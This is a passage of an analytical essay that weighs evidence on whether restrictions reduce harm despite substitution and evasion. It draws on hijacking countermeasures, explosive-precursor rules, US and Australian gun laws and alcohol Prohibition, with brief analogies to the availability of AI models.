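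Landes counted only hijackings, however. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data on all the main kinds of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. They predicted each kind of attack from the recent history of every kind, then tested whether the pattern shifted when a new policy started. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges, but assassinations rose in the long run.

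Kidnapping, like hijacking, gives a terrorist group hostages, a great deal of publicity and possibly a ransom. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, report that the groups switched mainly to kidnappings, which in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings. If so, h was above 1, and the metal detectors could have increased total harm. They also describe a run of hijackings from 1978 to 1981, after hijackers had found ways to evade the detectors.

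The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* describes Enders's result as one-for-one substitution into other types of attack. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime policies, a meta-analysis by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley found that airport security prevented about six hijackings per period and added about seven attacks of other kinds, with no significant change in the total. This is the strongest evidence for substitution among the cases here.

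This evidence is weaker than it looks. The meta-analysis pooled only five studies, and four of them used data from the same two decades, so they aren't five independent confirmations. They also had no unaffected comparison group. Kidnappings may have risen in the 1970s for political reasons, just as Dutch suicides by other methods rose for reasons that had little to do with gas. The timing is some evidence against that explanation, since Bandyopadhyay and Sandler show that hijackings and other hostage-taking often moved in opposite directions over the whole period.

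### Many hijackers were not terrorists

The hijackers' motives help reconcile the two sets of findings. In 1969, 96% of those who hijacked American planes wanted to go to Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. By 1972 only a quarter wanted to go there, and several of the rest wanted ransom money. Someone trying to reach Cuba gained nothing from kidnapping a diplomat, so he had no good substitute when he could no longer hijack a plane, whereas a terrorist group did.

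*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) sorts more than 800 hijackings around the world by motive. After the security measures of early 1973, new attempts by non-terrorists became significantly rarer, but attempts by terrorists did not. The paper concludes that the policies had no effect on terrorists' attempts.

That conclusion is stronger than the estimates support. The paper's coefficients imply that the rate of new attempts fell by about 63% among non-terrorists and 47% among terrorists. The estimate for terrorists is much less precise because it is based on 123 hijackings instead of 700, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. Dugan and colleagues call the support for a contrast weak. So the detectors may have deterred terrorists from hijacking about as well as they deterred everyone else, in which case the two groups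 would differ in what they did next.

Dugan and colleagues also found that hijackings became more frequent after a run of successful ones. They cite Holden's earlier estimate that each successful extortion hijacking in the United States between 1968 and 1972 inspired two further attempts. When imitation is that common, stopping one success prevents several later acts. The formula leaves this out, so it understates the effect of restrictions on harms that people imitate.

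### Chemicals that can make bombs

Controls on explosive precursors, the ordinary chemicals used to make home-made bombs, are a closer parallel to restrictions on AI than metal detectors are, because they restrict a good with many lawful uses. EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars the general public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations. Member states may license some exceptions, and sellers must report suspicious purchases. In 2018, a US National Academies committee examined similar controls on retail sales. It assessed the likely trade-offs of bans, licences and lighter measures but did not measure their effect on the number of attacks.

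Nobody seems to have measured that well. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. The review behind the CrimeSolutions figures found no evaluation even of the airport measures added since 2001.

Even better data may not show whether restricting the sale of bomb-making chemicals reduces attacks, because bombings are too rare in most countries for even a large effect to appear in the statistics. Reports of suspicious purchases are easier to count, but a rise in reports may only mean that shopkeepers have become more alert. An attacker who can't buy the chemicals may also use a vehicle or a knife instead, and that attack would be counted in different statistics, which nobody may connect with the restrictions.

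Precursor controls may have a benefit that the formula leaves out, which is that police have more chances to notice a buyer who has to apply for a licence or ask several shops. Even a planner who eventually finds the chemicals runs a risk that he would have avoided with an anonymous purchase. This benefit is plausible, but no one has shown how large it is.

### What decides whether a substitute cancels the gain

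Planning tends to raise s, but does not make it high by itself. Many of the hijackers bound for Cuba, for example, had planned, but no other method would have served their purpose.

An attacker's skill determines which substitutes they can use. A group that can hijack an aircraft already has weapons, recruits and some discipline, which are also useful in a kidnapping. A lone attacker who could follow one set of instructions may not be able to follow a harder one. The same restriction can therefore have a high s for an organisation and a low s for an amateur, even when both are equally determined.

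The quality of the next option determines h, and it can matter more than how many people switch. If 90% of the people who can't get the restricted good switch to a substitute that does 30% as much harm, the harm they do still falls by 73%. Sri Lanka banned the deadliest pesticides and left others on sale, so people who turned to another product were more likely to survive, and farmers could still protect their crops. Metal detectors left terrorist groups with an alternative that served them about as well and hurt more people.

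A restriction therefore works best when the next option is nearly as good for lawful users but much less useful for doing harm. Removing one of several equally dangerous goods does little to stop people who can switch easily, as users of AI models can.

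## Do gun laws reach people who would misuse guns?

Few American criminals buy their guns in a shop. In 2016 the US Bureau of Justice Statistics interviewed 24,848 prisoners, about a fifth of whom had a gun with them during the crime that put them in prison. Alper and Glaze (2019) report in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* that only 10% of these armed prisoners got the gun from a shop, pawnbroker, flea market or gun show. Another 43% got it on the street or from the underground market, 25% from a friend or relative, and 6% by theft. Only about 7% said the seller had run a background check.

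Interviews in Chicago gave similar results. In autumn 2013, a project by Philip Cook, Susan Parker and Harold Pollack interviewed 99 inmates of the Cook County Jail, and only two had bought their gun at a gun store, according to the Chicago Maroon. Most got guns from people they knew and trusted. Cook (2015), in *Observations on Underground Gun Markets*, explains that the sheriff picked the inmates for their involvement with guns and gangs and that most had long criminal records. They were therefore among the more determined of those who would misuse guns, and 99 people in one jail can't represent the whole country.

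The gun industry takes these numbers as proof that gun laws don't reach the people they are meant to stop. Keane (2019), in *Inmate Survey*, writing for the industry's trade association, adds that the share of state prisoners' guns that came from retailers has fallen by ten percentage points. But the share would also have fallen if background checks, which federal law has required of dealers since 1994, had stopped many offenders from buying at shops. Some of those offenders would have got guns elsewhere, and others would have gone without. Prison interviews can't show how many went without, because someone who failed to get a gun and so didn't shoot anyone is not in the sample. The interviews therefore describe how people evade a restriction, but they can't be used to estimate e, the formula's term for the share who succeed.

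Where armed offenders get their guns also differs by crime. Alper and Glaze's figures imply that about 14% of prisoners who were armed during a homicide had a gun from a retail source, compared with about 4% of those armed during a robbery. Robbers expect to need a gun and may already be barred from buying one, whereas some killers owned a gun lawfully and used it in a quarrel. Only about a fifth of all the armed prisoners said they had obtained the gun to use it in that crime.

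### Street guns start out in shops

Apart from homemade guns, nearly every gun on the street was first sold lawfully by a licensed dealer. It got there later through a private sale, a theft or a straw buyer, who passes the background check and hands the gun to someone else. UChicago News reports that two of every five guns recovered from crimes in Chicago were first sold by Illinois dealers, mainly in the city's suburbs. So a rule on the first sale can affect people who never buy from a dealer.

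A licensing law reaches people who use straw buyers by raising the price they pay. Suppose a pistol costs $500 new and a straw buyer charges $100 to buy it for someone else. The street price is then at least $600. If the state starts to require fingerprints and a licence in the buyer's own name, a straw buyer is easier to trace and may charge $400, which raises the price to $900. Fewer people will be willing to act as straw buyers, and their customers have to know one of them.

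The Chicago interviews somewhat weaken the objection that rules on new sales can do little because Americans already own several hundred million guns. Inmates tended to hold a gun for a short time, and typically only weeks or months passed between getting a gun and using it in a crime. People who keep replacing their guns have to keep finding sellers, and any of those deals can fall through. Pollack told UChicago News that "if the task is finding every gun, that feels hopeless", but that interfering with transactions seemed less hopeless.

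There is a little direct evidence that gun laws reach people who would misuse guns. Maryland began to require a licence for handgun purchases in 2013, and Cassandra Crifasi and colleagues later surveyed men on parole or probation in Baltimore. Roughly two in five said that handguns had become harder to get. The men may have had other reasons for saying so, and someone who keeps trying can still get a gun. There is far more research on the separate question of whether fewer people die.

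### What 207 studies add up to

RAND, an American research organisation, has spent a decade grading this research. *The Science of Gun Policy* (RAND, 2026) came out in January in its fifth and last scheduled edition. It draws on 207 studies of 18 types of law, up from 67 in the first edition.

RAND grades the evidence for each pairing of a law with an outcome, such as waiting periods with gun suicides. It calls the evidence limited when at least one sound study finds a clear effect and no equally good study contradicts it. Moderate evidence requires at least two such studies, and supportive evidence, the top grade, requires at least three that together use at least two independent data sets. Everything else is inconclusive, and The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, notes that few pairings get a higher grade. The grades reflect how sure researchers can be that an effect exists,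 not how large it is, so a law with a weak grade could still save more lives than one with a strong grade.

The table follows the account of the fifth edition by Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*.

| Law | Supportive | Moderate | Limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe storage where children live | Fewer gun suicides, gun homicides and accidental shootings among the young | | |
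| Higher minimum age to buy | Fewer gun suicides among the young | | Fewer suicides overall among young adults |
| Waiting period | | Fewer gun suicides; fewer homicides overall | Fewer suicides overall; fewer gun homicides |
| Background checks by dealers | | Fewer gun homicides | |
| Background checks on private sales | | Fewer homicides overall | |
| Permit to purchase | | | Fewer gun homicides; fewer homicides overall |
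| Gun ban under a domestic violence order | | Fewer killings of partners, by gun and overall | |
| Removal of guns from people in crisis ("red flag" laws) | | | Fewer gun suicides; fewer suicides overall |
| Easier permits to carry a hidden gun | More gun homicides; more homicides overall | More assaults | |
| Wider right to shoot in self-defence ("stand your ground") | More gun homicides; more homicides overall | | |

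The entries marked "overall" matter most here because they count deaths by every method, which accounts for substitution. Six of the eight restrictions have at least limited evidence of fewer deaths overall in some group. There would be no such evidence if people who couldn't get a gun used a knife or a rope instead.

Safe storage laws, the best-supported restriction, don't fit well with the argument that outlaws will get guns anyway, because these laws mostly keep guns from the owner's own children, who have no black market to turn to. Laws that bar known violent partners from having guns work better when they include a procedure for taking the guns away. A ban alone relies on the person to give up his guns, and some don't. RAND finds limited evidence that permit requirements and bans on high-capacity magazines reduce mass shootings, and little evidence on other laws, because mass shootings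 are too rare to study well.

The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, rejects RAND's review. In *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*, Williams points out that the philanthropists Laura and John Arnold have funded the project since 2018 and says the results were never in doubt. RAND discloses this funding, and many of its grades are inconclusive, which a sponsor seeking support for gun control might not have wanted. Readers who distrust the grades can check the main studies themselves.

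### Permits in Connecticut and Missouri

Under a permit-to-purchase law, people must get a licence before buying a gun from a shop or a private seller. They usually apply to the police, often in person and with fingerprints. Connecticut adopted such a law in 1995 and Missouri repealed one in 2007, so researchers can study both adoption and repeal.

In *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues compared each state with a synthetic control built from data for 1985 to 2017. After Connecticut adopted its purchaser licensing law, it had 28% fewer gun homicides and between 23% and 41% fewer gun suicides than its synthetic control. After Missouri repealed its licensing law, it had 47% more gun homicides and 24% more gun suicides than its synthetic control.

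Missouri also had 18% more homicides without guns than its synthetic twin. This shows no sign of substitution, because if killers had switched from knives to guns once handguns became easier to buy, homicides without guns should have fallen. But it is hard to see how the repeal could have caused more stabbings, so something else was probably making Missouri more violent. If that other cause also raised gun homicides by 18%, the repeal accounts for a rise of about 25% instead of 47%, which is still large.

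Connecticut has a similar problem. The review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* lists an earlier synthetic control study that estimated a 40% fall in gun homicides through 2005. A simpler difference-in-differences check gave a smaller figure. OrthoAtlanta's *Gun Licensing Laws Help Keep Murders, Suicides Down* mentions that the state also increasingly used a law that lets police take guns from people who threaten to harm themselves or others. That law may have contributed to the declines, especially in suicides.

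Permit laws are hard to study because very few states have changed them. *Racial and ethnic differences in the effects of state firearm laws* raises this problem with another study, whose permit estimates rest on two states. Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, compared 48 states and also found fewer gun homicides where buyers need permits. But states that require permits differ from others in many ways, so this comparison adds less evidence than a third change of law would. The term "limited evidence" seems about right for two natural experiments that agree, one of which has an obvious complication.

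### Background checks that changed nothing measurable

Maryland and Pennsylvania, the other two states in McCourt and colleagues' study, extended background checks to private handgun sales without requiring a permit. Deaths didn't fall consistently in either state. California had made a similar change in 1991, requiring a check for nearly every gun purchase and barring people with recent convictions for certain violent misdemeanours from having guns. Alvaro Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues (2019) compared California with a synthetic control over the following decade. They found no effect on gun homicides or gun suicides, according to Gun Watch (2020), a blog that reprints part of the abstract.

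Poor computer records may have kept background checks from working in the 1990s, so *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* (Kagawa, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2023) examined states that extended checks between 2013 and 2015, when records were better. In Colorado, Oregon and Washington, the change in gun homicides was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The study's model didn't fit Delaware. Together with the earlier results for Indiana, Tennessee, California, Maryland and Pennsylvania, these findings show no clear effect in eight states.

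This is the strongest evidence from guns for the objection, and Californian officials don't address it when they defend their laws. The Governor of California's *New Findings Continue to Show California's Gun Safety Laws Work* (2023) calculates that nearly 19,000 more people would have died in the state over a decade if its gun death rate had matched the rest of the country's. That calculation attributes the whole gap to the laws, including any part caused by other differences between California and the rest of the country.

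Permits may work where background checks do not partly because private sellers ignore the check requirement. The researchers' press release on California, reposted by the ammunition seller Fenix Ammunition, raises noncompliance as a possible reason. A private sale leaves few traces, and a seller who insists on a check loses time and perhaps a customer. A permit puts the first step on the buyer, who has to go to the police himself. The federal check at a dealer's counter, by contrast, is little obstacle to a straw buyer with a clean record. It normally takes minutes, and the sale may go ahead if the check is still incomplete after three business days, as *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* describes.

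RAND's grades seem to show the opposite, since checks on private sales get a moderate grade for total homicides and permits only a limited one. The conflict arises partly because RAND gives higher grades when studies that pool many states agree, and many states have extended their checks. The state-by-state comparisons suggest that any effect these pooled studies detect is small or depends on something else those states do. For a check without a permit, "no measurable effect on its own" is a fair reading of the record, and it is consistent with a rule that affects only the sellers who choose to follow it.

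### A few days' delay

A waiting period delays buying a gun, usually by two to seven days, but doesn't bar anyone from owning one. Any effect should therefore be on people acting in a temporary state of mind.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, collected every change in state waiting periods from 1970 to 2014 and compared the states that changed with those that did not. Waiting periods were associated with 17% fewer gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a year in an average state, and with 7–11% fewer gun suicides. Homicides by other means did not change significantly. In some versions of the analysis, people appear to have partly switched to other methods of suicide, and the fall in gun suicides disappears when each state is allowed its own trend.

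States that are already turning against violence may be more likely to adopt waiting periods. To avoid this bias, Luca and colleagues studied the Brady Act, a federal law that required 19 states to impose a five-day wait between 1994 and 1998. Gun homicides in those states again fell by 17%, and gun suicides fell by 6%.

Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook's earlier study of the Brady Act found no clear effect on homicide. Luca's team classified 16 states differently, because some "Brady states" already had waiting periods and others had adopted instant checks. The new classification looks more accurate, but a finding that depends on it is not very robust.

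The prisoner survey gives another reason to doubt that waiting periods prevent 17% of gun homicides. Only about 14% of prisoners who were armed during a homicide had a gun from a retail source, and most armed prisoners of all kinds had not obtained the gun for the crime. If a wait worked only by giving angry buyers time to calm down, it could hardly prevent a larger share of gun homicides than are committed with retail guns. The comparison is rough, because some of the prisoners came from states where waiting periods had already stopped killings by angry buyers, and because killers who also killed themselves never reached prison. A wait might also discourage straw buyers and so reduce the second-hand supply, but 17% still looks too high.

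A broader model by RAND researchers points to a smaller effect. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimated the effects of six classes of gun law together, using state death rates from 1979 to 2019. Individually, background checks and waiting periods had estimated effects on gun homicides close to zero. Yet states with the most restrictive laws of all six kinds had 20% lower gun mortality than those with the most permissive, according to The Trace. The laws may reinforce each other, or each may have a small effect that is only detectable when they are combined. Murphy and Morral (2026), in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, warn that every usual way of estimating such combined effects has serious limitations.

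The evidence for waiting periods is stronger for suicide, and the estimated effects are modest enough to be plausible. A 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley found that waiting periods cut gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by 2%, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. Guns account for roughly half of American suicides, so a 5% fall in gun suicides would lower the total by about 2.5% if nobody switched methods. The estimated fall of 2% suggests that other methods offset around a fifth of the benefit, close to the figure for the Swiss army reform. Both percentages are rounded, so the true offset could easily be zero or twice as large.

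### Australia after Port Arthur, and after Bondi

Almost all the American laws leave the guns themselves on sale, but Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns for ordinary owners. The federal and state governments agreed to the ban after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania in April 1996. They also required a licence, registration of every gun and a "genuine reason" for having one, which could not be self-defence. They bought back about 650,000 guns, perhaps a fifth of the country's stock.

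Simon Chapman, Philip Alpers and colleagues made the best-known case for the reform in *Australia's 1996 Gun Law Reforms* (2006). Australia had 13 mass shootings with at least five dead in the 18 years before the reform and none in the decade after, when the old rate would have produced about seven. In *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (2010), Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill compared states by how many guns per head owners handed in. Gun suicides fell most where the buyback took the most guns, and other kinds of death did not rise significantly to offset the fall. Homicides also seemed to fall more in those states, but the estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive.

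The critics start from the fact that gun deaths were already falling. Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran, in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death* (2007), projected the earlier trend forward and found that gun homicides afterwards were about where the trend would have put them. Wang-Sheng Lee and Sandy Suardi, in *The Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths* (2010), searched the death records for a break in the trend at the time of the reform and found no good evidence of one. McPhedran and Baker also pointed to New Zealand, which kept semi-automatic rifles legal and yet, after a gunman killed six people at Raurimu in February 1997, went more than a decade without another mass shooting. (That comparison looks different since 2019, when a man with semi-automatic weapons killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch.)

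Chapman himself later conceded some of this. With Alpers and Michael Jones, he extended the data to 2013 and found that gun deaths had fallen faster after the reform. But suicides and homicides without guns had also begun to fall, by even more, so the three concluded that they couldn't attribute the change in gun deaths to the law. This finding counts equally against the claim that the reform caused the decline and the claim that people moved to other methods.

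Australia had fewer than 100 gun homicides a year in the early 1990s. With numbers that small, a statistical test for a break in the trend could miss a real fall of 20%, so Lee and Suardi's result is weak evidence that the reform failed. The reform probably reduced gun suicides, but its effect on ordinary homicide is unknown. The long gap in mass shootings is hard to explain by luck alone, although mass shootings come in waves and inspire imitators, so any calculation from the old rate understates the chance that the gap was luck.

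On 14 December 2025 two gunmen, a father and son, killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The father had a gun licence, and his legally registered guns were enough to carry out the attack. New South Wales soon limited most owners to four guns, with a higher limit for farmers and some others. In January 2026 the federal parliament approved a new national buyback, tighter checks and tighter import rules.

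It is too early to know what these changes have done, and their effect on mass shootings will stay unknown for many years. The limit on how many guns a person can own is the hardest to defend as a way to prevent another attack like Bondi, because a man with four guns can still arm himself and his son. It may do more against gun theft, since each house would have fewer guns to steal. Stricter checks on who gets and keeps a licence address the actual failure more directly, but only if the police can recognise a dangerous licence holder before he acts.

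### Guns that cross borders

Australia is an island with one set of national gun laws, whereas anyone can drive from one American state to another with different laws. Only two in five of Chicago's crime guns come from Illinois dealers, so most of the rest must have come from other states. According to the Governor of California's figures, 30% of the out-of-state guns that police recover in California trace to Arizona, 14% to Nevada and 10% to Texas.

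Traces like these show where guns came from, but not whether weak laws were the reason. Arizona is also close, and people take their guns with them when they move. Brian Knight's *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities* (2013) separated these explanations by analysing gun flows between all pairs of states. Guns moved disproportionately from states with weak laws to states with strict ones. They also moved mostly between nearby states, and criminals were more likely to have guns where neighbouring states had weak laws.

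So people do evade gun laws by bringing guns in from other states, but distance limits this. If smuggling took almost no effort, a strict state surrounded by other strict states would be no better off than one next door to a lax state. Similarly, Arnold and Priestley found that waiting periods had the largest effect on suicide in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. Some people in a crisis may drive twenty minutes to avoid a three-day wait, but apparently fewer will drive for an hour or more.

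The clearest test comes from the Mexican border. The US federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, which allowed dealers in Texas, Arizona and New Mexico to sell them, while California kept its own ban. In *Cross-Border Spillover* (2013), Arindrajit Dube, Oeindrila Dube and Omar García-Ponce compared Mexican towns near those three states with towns near California. After 2004, gun homicides, total homicides and gun seizures all rose more in the towns near the three states, where the researchers estimated more than 200 additional deaths a year. The increase was concentrated where drug trafficking was heavy and local elections had become competitive, which suggests that the weapons made an existing conflict deadlier.

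The users in that case were criminal organisations with money, contacts and strong reasons to find guns elsewhere. Mexico's own strict gun laws had not disarmed them. Yet a change in supply across the border altered how many people died, and total homicides moved along with gun homicides. Determined misusers can therefore evade a law and still respond to the price of illegal guns. The study covers only about the first two years after the ban expired, and Mexican traffickers may have changed their behaviour for other reasons in just those places, but it is hard to think of another cause that would stop at the Californian border.

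Places with lax rules supply both guns and AI models to places with stricter ones, so the effect of a restriction depends on the laxest supplier within reach. Distance gives a strict state some protection from smuggled guns, but none from AI models, which can be downloaded.

### What lawful owners pay

A waiting period makes a lawful buyer take a second trip and go a few days without the gun. A permit adds a fee, fingerprinting and perhaps weeks of waiting. Under bans and limits, owners lose the gun itself, offset by any compensation the government pays. Each burden is small or moderate, but it falls on everyone who buys. If dealers in a state with a waiting period sell 200,000 handguns a year, Luca and colleagues' estimate of 36 homicides prevented implies about 5,600 delayed sales for each life saved. If the true effect is a quarter as large, the figure is about 22,000.

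Most of those delays are only nuisances, but they are more serious for someone in immediate danger, such as a woman whose former partner has threatened to kill her. Nobody knows how often a delay leaves such a person defenceless, and research on defensive gun use in general is poor. Estimates of how many times a year Americans use a gun against an attacker range from 108,000 to 2.5 million, according to UConn ARMS. The National Research Council's *Firearms and Violence* (2005) found that researchers didn't agree on what to count.

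The high figures come from small telephone surveys, in which a few wrong answers can greatly distort the result. If one respondent in a hundred reports a defensive use that never happened, the estimate for a country with 250 million adults will include 2.5 million such uses. The low figure comes from a survey in which interviewers ask about defence only after people say they were victims of a crime, so it may miss cases in which the gun stopped the crime from happening.

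This gap has persisted throughout RAND's project. In *The Science of Gun Policy*, Morral, Ramchand and colleagues (2018) found essentially no usable research on four of the outcomes they set out to study, three of which mattered mainly to gun owners or the gun industry. Eight years and 140 studies later, Napoletano still lists defensive use, hunting and the industry among the major gaps. Researchers have therefore measured the benefits of gun laws far better than the drawbacks, and people tend to treat unmeasured drawbacks as if they were zero.

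The missing number may not matter much for permits and waiting periods, since most lawful buyers eventually get the gun and only go without it in the meantime. It could be decisive for a ban. Australia avoided the question by refusing to accept self-defence as a reason for owning a gun, a rule most Americans would not accept.

Most gun owners support some restrictions. *Gun owners' assessment of gun safety policy* reports that 73% of American gun owners favoured background checks on all sales, though most wanted to see the details of the law first, and 48% favoured permits to buy or possess a gun. Among people who had recently bought a gun, 79% supported universal checks and 56% supported a police licence, according to *Political violence, racial violence, and new gun ownership*. Background checks are more popular than permits or licences and require less of the buyer, but unlike those measures,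 they have no clear effect on deaths in the state-by-state comparisons.

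## Did banning alcohol reduce drinking and its harms?

National Prohibition lasted from January 1920 to December 1933. Unlike most American gun laws, it closed almost all of a very large legal market. Before it, American brewers alone made nearly 19 gallons of beer a year for every person in the country. The record of Prohibition is mixed, although many people remember the speakeasies and gangsters and take the period as proof that bans don't work. The record also covers enough years to show how evasion changes after a ban begins.

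### A ban on selling, not on drinking

The Eighteenth Amendment outlawed making, selling, transporting, importing or exporting intoxicating drinks. Congress set the limit at 0.5% alcohol, which ruled out even weak beer (Owens, 2009, *Are underground markets really more violent?*). But only six states set aside any money to enforce the amendment.

Federal Prohibition did not forbid people to drink alcohol or keep it at home (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka 2020, *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*). Doctors could prescribe it, churches could use it, and factories could make it for industry. Brewers could make real beer if they then removed most of the alcohol. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron 2003) describes how alcohol produced under these exemptions reached drinkers, adding to the supply from smuggling and home distilling.

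For drinkers, Prohibition mostly made alcohol more expensive and harder to get. Jacks and colleagues report that prices rose at least fivefold. Dills and Miron think the rise was smaller, because the original price surveys weren't adjusted for inflation of about 75% and showed some bootleggers selling below the old legal price.

### Estimating consumption without sales figures

There is no direct measure of how much Americans drank during Prohibition, because there were almost no legal sales to record. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates it from figures that tend to follow drinking: deaths from cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and alcoholism, mental hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. The method uses the relationship between each figure and recorded consumption in normal years to estimate consumption during Prohibition.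 For example, if 10% less drinking normally went with 5% fewer arrests, a 20% fall in arrests would suggest about 40% less drinking.

By one estimate, alcohol consumption fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level when the ban began, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. Consumption was about the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, and it took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

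The recovery may have been smaller than it looks. Arrests rise when police try harder, and deaths from alcoholism rise when liquor becomes more poisonous, even if people drink no more. Legal sales in 1934 were only 37% of their 1910 peak, according to Jacks and colleagues. But that figure leaves out any bootleg liquor people were still drinking, and the Depression had left them with less to spend.

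Cirrhosis is the most disputed of these measures. It killed an average of 7.3 Americans per 100,000 a year during Prohibition, compared with 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. But Dills and Miron point out that the rate began to fall in 1908 and had nearly reached its low by 1919, before the national ban started. Earlier state bans don't explain this early decline, since the steepest falls came in states such as New York and Pennsylvania, where alcohol was still legal. Several earlier writers credited the national ban with cutting cirrhosis deaths by almost half, but they compared a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925, so their estimates included some of the decline from before the ban.

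Dills and Miron conclude that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10–20%, after allowing for income, alcohol taxes, the age of the population and the British cirrhosis rate, which they used as a stand-in for changing attitudes to drink. Their result depends a good deal on the choice of model, with individual versions ranging from a 31% fall to a 21% rise.

This estimate is compatible with Miron and Zwiebel's, though it seems much smaller. Dills and Miron's figures imply that 10% less drinking goes with only 4–7% fewer cirrhosis deaths, so a 10–20% fall in deaths would correspond to 14–50% less drinking. That range includes the 30–40% reduction Miron and Zwiebel found for the later years. Cirrhosis also mostly reflects the heaviest drinkers, who hardly respond to price in some of the research that Dills and Miron cite, so many moderate drinkers could have cut down while most heavy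 drinkers kept drinking by buying alcohol illegally.

### Deaths before and after repeal

Thirty-two states restricted alcohol before the national ban, but only 13 of them also banned imports from other states. Alabama, for example, let people bring in two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. Dills and Miron found that the state laws had little effect on cirrhosis. But Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth-Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, found that the bans significantly reduced deaths from alcohol-related disease and poor decisions. They dated each law from when enforcement began and allowed for counties that were already dry.

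Law and Marks's data on dry counties may be unreliable. Jacks and colleagues checked entries from the same source for a few states in the 1880s and 1890s, and about three-quarters were wrong. For example, the source lists all of Ohio as dry after a vote in 1883, although the courts had struck the vote down. Random errors of this kind usually hide an effect instead of creating one, so they cast more doubt on the size of the result than on its direction.

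Better evidence comes from the end of Prohibition, when states and counties could decide whether to allow sales. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2021), in *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, compared groups of three nearby counties from 1933 to 1939. One county in each group allowed alcohol, another stayed dry but had a wet neighbour, and the third stayed dry and had only dry neighbours. Relative to the third, repeal raised infant mortality by 4.0% in wet counties and 4.7% in dry counties with a wet neighbour. That amounts to about 27,000 additional infant deaths nationwide.

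Jacks and colleagues think the cause was drinking during pregnancy, which few people then knew was dangerous, but no records of mothers' drinking survive to confirm this. The similar results for wet counties and their dry neighbours suggest that a county's ban achieved little when people could buy alcohol across the county line, much as strict gun laws are less effective near a state with lax ones.

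### Liquor that poisoned its drinkers

Bootleggers got much of their alcohol by redistilling industrial spirit. The government had long required manufacturers to add poisons to this spirit to deter drinking. In the mid-1920s it demanded much more methanol, which is almost impossible to remove by redistilling. Estimates of deaths from poisoned alcohol range from 1,600 to 11,700 a year. The lower figure counts only deaths from the required additives, so a good part of the harm came from how officials enforced the ban.

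In *Urban Mortality*, Jacks and colleagues found that deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6%, or about 3,277 a year, in cities that legalised alcohol sales. They attribute the fall to fewer poisonings. But the category also includes deaths from lightning and venomous animals, and the records don't list poisonings separately for each city. In a longer series for larger cities, the effect was no longer statistically significant by the fourth year.

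The same economists estimate that repeal also led to 4,493 more infant deaths a year. Subtracting the deaths that repeal prevented suggests a net increase of about 1,200 deaths a year, but an error in either estimate could easily reverse that result. The net figure also omits deaths from chronic disease, which appear only after many years of drinking.

Poisoned liquor raises g, the relative harm of the illicit version. If drinkers who gave up alcohol turned to nothing else, each bootleg drink would have had to do more than three times the usual harm to cancel the ban's benefit when bootleg consumption was 30% of the old level, but only about one and a half times when it was 65%. The same bad liquor therefore offset more of the ban's benefit as evasion grew. Smuggling also favoured spirits over beer, because beer was bulky for its value, and drug crackdowns can likewise favour more potent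 drugs.

### Did Prohibition cause a wave of murders?

Illegal traders can't take disputes to court, so some settle them with violence. Miron's *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol* (1999) found that the national homicide rate rose when the government spent more on enforcing its bans, and concluded that enforcement was partly the cause. Graphs of American murders seem to fit this, rising steeply up to 1933 and falling steeply afterwards.

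Owens shows that most of this rise came from changes in which states were counted. The national figures covered only ten states in 1900 and did not cover every state until 1933. States added to the figures just before Prohibition had especially high murder rates, so including them would have raised the average even if no state's rate had changed. A later reconstruction by Douglas Eckberg, which fills in the missing states, shows no dramatic crime wave.

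Owens then compared states as they adopted and repealed bans, and found that murder rates did not rise on average when alcohol became illegal. The growth of cities explained much more of the trend. But bans may still have caused gang killings if they also prevented about as many drunken ones. Owens looked for signs of this in the ages of murder victims, since most people killed in modern drug markets are in their twenties, while victims of drunken violence vary more in age. *The American Temperance Movement and Market-Based Violence* (Owens, 2014) reports that victims' ages did become more concentrated in that range as bans spread.

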